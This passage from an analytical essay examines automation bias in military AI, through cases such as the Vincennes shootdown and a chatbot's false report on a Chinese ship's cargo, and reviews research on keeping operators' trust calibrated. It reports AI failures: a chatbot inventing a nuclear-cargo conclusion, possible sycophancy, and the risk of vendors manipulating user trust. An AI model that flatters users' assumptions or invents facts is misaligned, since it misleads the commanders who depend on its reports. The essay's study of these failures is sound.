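| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Aegis recorded an altitude of 7,800 feet only after the missiles had hit and the airliner was falling. Some witnesses may have remembered this reading as earlier than it was. But that cannot easily explain everything, because the captain cited reports of a descent as one of his reasons for firing.

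The crew had reason to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The airliner left 27 minutes after any scheduled departure and did not answer radio warnings.

An operator also picked up a military transponder code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield, so the code may have come from another aircraft there. He announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner on the large screens the captain used.

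Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds from learning of a possible threat to deciding to fire. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, and Rogers usually left the smaller readouts to operators who had more training with them. His main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but relied on his colleagues' reports. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," the adviser testified, explaining that he had reacted to people he considered reliable. Rogers fired two missiles. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

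Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. Medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects a certain pattern of events rejects information that does not fit it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because, even without it, the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and heading for the ship. Crist censured the adviser on air threats, but the Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn after Crowe objected.

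Vincennes is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so it gave no advice on whether this one was an airliner. The crew put too much trust in one misleading transponder reading, as did Rogers and his adviser in their colleagues' altitude reports.

### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, because of a chatbot's mistake. The Pentagon did not comment, and the account relies on unnamed sources.

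Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the assessment into a standard intelligence report.

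Commanders knew only what was in the report. It was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and they treated it as accurate. Nobody has said how long they had to check it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the Chinese ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and stopped the operation.

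No investigators have published conclusions. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that the CNN report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear what checks anyone made and whether the analyst knew about the mistake. Sycophancy might have contributed if the analyst asked a question that assumed the ship was carrying nuclear components, but none of the accounts gives the question's wording.

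The analyst may have over-trusted the chatbot, but the commanders could not have if they did not know anyone had used one. They trusted the analyst and the procedures that normally support an intelligence report.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers were failing to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the information came from.

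### What reviewers did with Lavender

Israel's use of Lavender during the war in Gaza is undisputed, but accounts differ on what the system did and how carefully people reviewed its output. Keating relays a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military rejected this account when it appeared in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

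Records of individual reviews, including how long each took and how many recommendations the reviewers rejected, would be much better evidence of whether analysts examined recommendations independently than a rule requiring it or interviews with some personnel. The analysts may not have followed the rule, and the interviews cannot show how often others followed it. Israeli personnel resisted a targeting aid in experiments described by Schneier on Security, but they were not working under wartime orders, so the experiments do not establish how analysts behave under those orders.

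Even if the reviewers rubber-stamped Lavender's recommendations, as alleged, they may not have over-trusted it. An officer who approves every recommendation because he thinks they are all correct over-trusts a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Another officer may know the error rate and still approve every recommendation because his commanders have decided to accept that rate. His trust is well calibrated, and telling him about the errors would not change what he does.

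Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a congressional commission that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine operates within limits that people have set, according to Military Times.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike.

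The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. Keating writes that outdated data probably caused the strike.

AI's role is less clear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Military Times reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven enabled strikes on 1,000 targets that day, and that Palantir later changed the system to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. That change suggests Palantir saw a weakness, but does not establish that Maven recommended the school as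 a target.

No detailed public account explains how people reviewed this target. Pentagon policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. In the CSIS description of Maven, a user selects a target and orders the strike. Witnesses before the commission questioned how far such a step proves human control. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

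Careful review might still have missed the mistake, because the recommendation matched the outdated record. To discover the school, a reviewer would have needed recent images, the website or another source that did not depend on that record. Feldstein warned against blaming AI for every such problem and pointed out that it can help people verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

### From one person's trust to an institution's

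Armed forces create some of the time pressure on their operators. The Patriot crew had about a minute to respond to the approaching Tornado, but the Army had also trained them to engage early. Waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile. Commanders can decide in advance how much of that danger to accept, while an operator with a minute left will probably do what he has practised.

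Time pressure cannot explain every case. A planned boarding allows more time than an incoming missile, yet aircraft still took off in response to the false report on the Chinese ship.

In a chain of command, the person who makes a decision may not see the evidence first-hand. On the Vincennes, junior operators reported to the adviser on air threats, who in turn advised Rogers. The same adviser told the task force commander that the aircraft was an F-14. The commander could not verify this in the time available, and agreed to the engagement. Crowe argued that a captain in battle has to rely on his subordinates because he cannot check every piece of data. He was right, but this means that several people may approve a decision when only one of them has checked the evidence.

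Suppose a check catches 80 percent of false reports. If an analyst, a supervisor and a commander each check the evidence independently, 0.8 percent get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the supervisor and commander skip their checks because they assume the analyst has checked, 20 percent get through, although each report still carries three approvals. Adding people does not guarantee extra checks. Skitka's two-person crews caught no more of the aid's mistakes than people working alone.

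Checking a large volume of recommendations thoroughly takes many hours. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour day for 42 people. A large headquarters could provide that many people, and could also review many targets before a war begins, so the number of strikes does not show that review was superficial. But a commander who sets the number of strikes without setting aside enough hours for checking has decided, perhaps without noticing, that reviewers will rely on the software.

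A report can also obscure where its information came from. The Chinese ship report presented a chatbot's conclusion in the form commanders expected from an analyst. On the Vincennes, the screens displayed a crew member's guess as a label beside radar data. In both cases, people further up the chain of command could not easily tell which parts a machine had produced and which a person had inferred. According to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the US government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

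Institutions also need to learn about mistakes after the event. The Army had evidence of Patriot's classification problems before 2003 but did not pass it on to crews. More recently, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had ended funding for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and that staff working on the issue had left or moved to other jobs. The Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties do not have to record whether AI contributed to a strike. Commanders may therefore have no reliable figure for how often AI-assisted targeting is wrong.

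## Ways to keep trust in line with performance

A commander who knows how often an AI adviser is wrong still has to get operators to act on that knowledge. Designers and trainers can intervene at several points between the early plan and the officer's approval of it. Researchers have tested five general remedies, mostly on civilians, but remedies aimed at the adviser's apparent anticipation of operators' intentions are still largely proposals.

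| Remedy | What it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the operator's judgement first | Whether she has a view of her own to compare with the advice | Experiments with civilians |
| Pauses and prompts | How carefully she considers the advice | Experiments with civilians, mixed results |
| Training that includes failures | How much she checks | A small laboratory experiment |
| Confidence displays that change | Her trust in a particular label | A simulator experiment with pilots |
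| Help that adapts to her trust | Her tendency to follow or reject advice | Experiments with laypeople and doctors |
| Showing the inferred goal and letting her correct it | Her belief that the software reads her mind | Flown in the Apache, but no test of its effect on trust |
| A threat assessment that ignores her preference | Agreement that only echoes her | Reasoned proposal |

### Recording her judgement first

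The console can hold back the adviser's label and plan until the officer has entered her own label by pressing a key for "hostile," "harmless" or "unknown." An officer who sees the adviser's label first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If she answers first, and the software never passes her answer to the adviser, she also learns something from whether the two labels match.

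An operator who answers before seeing the AI's advice may still abandon her answer. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation all answered before the robot did, but reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose patients before an AI gave its own diagnosis. When the doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower.

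The record is useful even if she changes her mind, because her commander can later see how often she switched to the adviser's label and whether switching made her more accurate.

At five seconds per answer, 200 labels would take the operator about 17 minutes a week. If the console asked only about the ten aircraft that the adviser had labelled hostile, she would soon realise that every aircraft she was asked about had that label. Adding 30 other aircraft at random would make the label harder to guess, and answering for all 40 would take a little over three minutes. During the intercept itself, her answer would take only five of the roughly 30 seconds that the early plan saves her in typing and waiting.

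### Pauses and prompts

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this remedy and two others in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment in which 199 people used an AI to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals. They called all three "cognitive forcing functions," features that interrupt a quick decision and make people reason about it. One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only when asked. The three designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did.

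Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An officer who finds a prompt irritating may learn to click through it.

Ashktorab and colleagues tested three forcing functions of their own with 34 people, who each completed eight tasks. The participants answered questions about company policies with the help of a language model that sometimes invented facts. The forcing functions improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented facts. People often added the model's text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. An officer could similarly record "possible airliner" and then approve a plan that treats the aircraft as hostile.

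Displaying advice only on request is the opposite of anticipating what the officer wants. A proposed compromise is for the adviser to prepare its plan early but show only a small "plan ready" mark until the officer opens it. She would keep most of the time saved but would still have to decide that she wanted a plan. This might also reduce under-trust, since Ashktorab and colleagues cite research suggesting that people resist advice they did not ask for.

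The timing of a pause seems to matter. In one experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, people who had just reported high trust in the AI had to wait ten seconds after seeing its answer to a science question. The pause reduced their reliance on wrong answers. People with low trust saw a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before it answered, which made little difference. Perhaps a pause helps only when people already have the advice and can use the time to examine it.

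Ten seconds is a small part of the officer's four minutes but a sixth of the minute the Patriot crew had. She could also save the pause for the decision she cannot reverse, which is authorising a pilot to fire. She can send one fighter towards the unidentified aircraft while she reads the flight plans, because she can call it back, and its pilot may be able to identify the aircraft by sight.

### Training that includes failures

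In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check an aid more after seeing it fail. Twenty-four people learned to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to respond. Half saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the other half were only told that it could make mistakes. The researchers then compared the readings each person looked at with those needed to verify a diagnosis.

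People who had experienced failures checked significantly more, though still less than they needed to. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The experiment is small, but its results are consistent with Skitka's finding that a warning alone is weak protection.

An exercise for the air-defence officer should therefore include an airliner that the adviser marks as hostile. It should also include an attacker that the adviser marks as harmless and another for which it displays nothing, because practice with false alarms may not teach her to look for missed attackers. Patriot crews in 2003 had little practice of this kind.

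Training with added failures could also put an officer off a good adviser. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model make mistakes put people off using it. Suppose four of the 40 labels in an exercise are wrong, but the adviser gets only one in 100 wrong on real watches. An officer who thinks the exercise is typical will expect ten times as many mistakes as the adviser really makes. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling her that they added the failures and showing her the adviser's real record.

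In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days to create a curriculum on AI for national security staff. The curriculum must cover the capabilities and limitations of current AI, but the memorandum does not require practice with AI failures.

### Confidence that changes with the situation

An operator who knows only an aid's overall reliability cannot tell which pieces of advice to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an alternative in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and helped them respond. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses, so a wrong diagnosis could be dangerous.

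Fifteen of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other 15 could see its confidence change during the flight. The second group stalled less often and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the participants were professionals and the researchers measured their actions as well as their beliefs.

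In the air-defence case, the label might read "hostile, 85%" in clear conditions and fall to "hostile, 60%" when the enemy starts jamming the radar. If a one-minute check of the flight plans reveals 80 percent of wrong labels, 100 checks would expose 12 mistakes at 85 percent and 32 at 60 percent. The officer could use her limited time for the checks likely to catch the most mistakes. She might also reject more correct labels at 60 percent, but at that level she can't catch the errors without some such rejections.

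Displaying an AI's confidence helps only if the figures are accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason simulated one AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and another whose confidence was too high. People using the overconfident AI learned after every question whether it had been right, and low trust was most common among them. But an officer who rarely learns an aircraft's true identity could go on believing inflated figures for months.

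Software can also report high confidence in a case its designers did not foresee. The Tornado's descent met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence figure based on those criteria might have reassured the Patriot crew. If the console displays the adviser's estimate of the officer's goal, designers should keep it well away from the label so that she does not confuse the two.

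### Help that adapts to the operator's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason mainly propose that the software adapt to how much the user trusts it at that moment. Their participants each worked through 30 science questions or medical cases. After each one, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the rating was below 5, the AI added reasons for its next answer. When the rating was above 8, the AI added a reason or two why its next answer might be wrong.

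The added doubts reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent across the three versions of the experiment. Giving the same doubts with every answer helped less, and in one version people with high trust did worse with constant doubts than with none. They may have stopped reading the doubts closely.

Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but in one, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1:

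| Trust before the question | Outcome | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Followed a wrong answer that contradicted theirs | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 | Rejected a correct answer that contradicted theirs | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 or below 5 | Final answer was right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The columns may cover slightly different kinds of people, because the extra explanations could raise or lower trust and so change who counted as highly trusting.

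A larger difficulty for military use is that the AIs in these experiments were wrong often. The calibrated version of the simulated AI, for example, was right 71 percent of the time. Suppose that added doubts make an officer follow 45 percent of wrong labels instead of 60 percent, but also make her reject 8 percent of correct labels instead of 5 percent. The effect over 200 labels depends on the adviser's error rate:

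| Adviser's error rate | Fewer wrong labels followed | More correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 5.7 |

With the more accurate adviser, the doubts are worthwhile only if following a wrong label does nearly four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That is probably the case for "hostile" labels on possible airliners but not for fuel calculations. Srinivasan and Thomason's combined measure of inappropriate reliance would improve by the same 12 points in both rows, because it adds the two rates without accounting for how often each kind of mistake can occur.

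Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that their thresholds do not depend on whether trust is deserved. High trust may be appropriate if the AI is much more accurate than its user, and an officer who rightly trusts the AI's fuel calculations would receive unnecessary reasons to doubt them.

The software also needs an estimate of how much the officer trusts it. An officer on watch cannot stop to rate her trust after every label, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the record of earlier answers. The estimates correlated only moderately with the trust people reported (0.25 to 0.51), and none of the methods identified moments of high or low trust well. An adviser that accurately predicts the officer's next request could therefore still estimate her trust poorly.

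Srinivasan and Thomason warn that developers could use better estimates of users' trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users when software is modelling their trust. A vendor that wanted officers to use its adviser more could send them reassuring messages when they were sceptical.

### Showing what the adviser inferred

When the intercept plan appears, a line beside it could read, "Inferred goal: intercept. You checked fuel and measured distance. These actions were not used to identify the aircraft." This would explain the plan's timing before the officer began to think the adviser could read her mind. It would also show her that the adviser had used her clicks to infer her intention, not to identify the aircraft.

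The Apache's associate had buttons for this purpose, but the researchers did not compare crews with and without them or measure whether the buttons affected trust. Any effect may well be only partial, since most of the students in Raz's course believed in the hair-dryer scanner despite what he had taught them.

The line takes a few seconds to read and takes up space on a crowded screen. It may also make the adviser seem more competent, because a sensible explanation of one function can raise an operator's opinion of the others. An adviser built on a language model may have no explicit goal to display. Developers could ask the model to name one, but its answer might not match the process that produced the plan.

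The operator should be able to correct the console's estimate of her goal with one press. Pressing "identify instead" would change the estimate without waiting for further clicks, and the console could replace the intercept plan with a list of airliners due on that route. Designers should not treat her silence as confirmation, since she may be too busy to correct a wrong guess.

Letting the operator correct the adviser's inferred goal doesn't help when the adviser has inferred her goal correctly but the goal rests on a mistake. If she wrongly believes that an airliner is hostile and wants to intercept it, the inferred goal will look right to her, so she will have no reason to correct it.

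### A threat assessment that does not know what she wants

To catch such a mistake, the adviser needs an assessment of the aircraft that does not depend on the officer's wishes. Developers could divide the work between separate programs:

1. The intent program receives her clicks, requests and profile, and estimates her goal.
2. The assessment program receives the radar track, transponder signals, flight plans and intelligence, and estimates what the aircraft is.
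3. The planning program receives both results and prepares a plan.

The console must display the assessment whether or not it supports the plan. If the console showed only assessments that supported the inferred goal, the officer would see repeated agreement and miss the objections.

With a language model, developers could run the assessment as a separate task, without giving the model the conversation or the officer's profile. They would also have to replace her wording with a neutral question, because "plan an intercept of the hostile" contains her conclusion. The results of Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that leaving out the profile would reduce sycophancy but not remove it. Dividing a tactical adviser's work this way is a proposal based on reasoning.

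Developers can at least test whether an officer's preferences affect only the plans the system suggests, and not how it labels a radar contact. They could replay the same radar data with the clicks and profile of an officer who likes to intercept early, then with those of an officer who usually waits. The plans may differ, but the label and its confidence score should stay the same.

The division can also exclude useful evidence. If a colleague phones the officer about an airliner with an electrical fault, the assessment program needs that information. She could enter it as a report, with its source and time, while the software keeps her opinion that the aircraft is hostile out of the assessment. But sometimes the operator's behaviour is itself evidence. The Apache's associate inferred enemy fire from evasive manoeuvres, which a strict division would have excluded. One solution is to display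 two assessments, one with evidence from the operator's behaviour and one without, and mark any disagreement.

If the officer makes a separate assessment, the adviser's agreement is stronger evidence that the assessment is correct. The officer still needs to check another source, such as the flight plans, because faulty radar data could mislead them both.

### What the rules require

Under the January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, people who command or operate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand. It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what an operator must check. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it may not apply to an adviser that only recommends a plan.

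The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The only bias its public text mentions is ideological bias.

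Governments that endorse the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy agree that people who use or approve the use of military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it fits the officer's adviser better than the directive does. It is not legally binding, and each government decides what counts as enough training.

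A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The chair's draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and described these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. An AI adviser whose plans need an officer's approval would fall outside that description, however rarely she rejected one. The wording may have changed since, as the experts continued their work ahead of a review conference in November 2026.

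In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision to US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. In current practice, as described there, a human initiates the action. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, the military should, under the doctrine, be careful about relying too heavily on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

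An officer who has to start an attack herself can prevent a wrong one by doing nothing. If the software starts it and she only monitors, the attack goes ahead unless she notices the mistake and intervenes. The Patriot missile system's automatic mode worked this way, according to Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown.

### Who puts the rules into practice

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI in a report of 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in these systems through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring.

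The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

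The military services and defence agencies carry out much of the plan, so three people do not have to supervise 378 uses of AI by themselves. But officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the council's break they had faced problems that closer collaboration could have eased.

GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of them at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the department had set out these principles in a memo, which has less force than a formal instruction.

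Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, but their answers on monitoring matter for calibration. If nobody records an adviser's mistakes after deployment, a commander has no current error rate to give the officer, and designers cannot check whether the confidence figures on her screen are still accurate. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

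### Whether approval is a check

A rule requiring human approval determines who makes the decision, but critics such as Mysyshyn object that it does not ensure the person has examined anything. Skitka's experiment supports them, because the students in it carried out most of the aid's wrong instructions themselves.

A commander cannot tell from approval rates alone whether officers are checking the plans they review. Suppose two officers each review 100 plans, two of which are wrong, and each approves 98. The first rejected the two wrong plans, while the second rejected two at random and had only about a 4 percent chance of catching even one of the wrong plans.

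He could tell them apart by adding wrong plans to exercises and counting how many each officer catches. He could also require an officer to name one piece of evidence that did not come from the adviser, such as an entry in the flight plans, before authorising a shot. An officer in a hurry might cite the first entry she found, so he would need to review some of her reasons afterwards. Both measures are proposals, and the second could take one of her four minutes.

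Defenders of required approval can reply that even an imperfect reviewer sometimes stops a disaster, as when officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. An approval rule at least guarantees that someone has the authority to intervene, although that person also needs time and information from a source other than the adviser.

A strict check can also do harm. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot launches could have done so if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles. Commanders could instead vary the check by type of target. They might let a crew fire at a fast ballistic missile based on the system's label alone when no friendly aircraft are nearby, but require independent confirmation for anything flying at the speed and height of an airliner.
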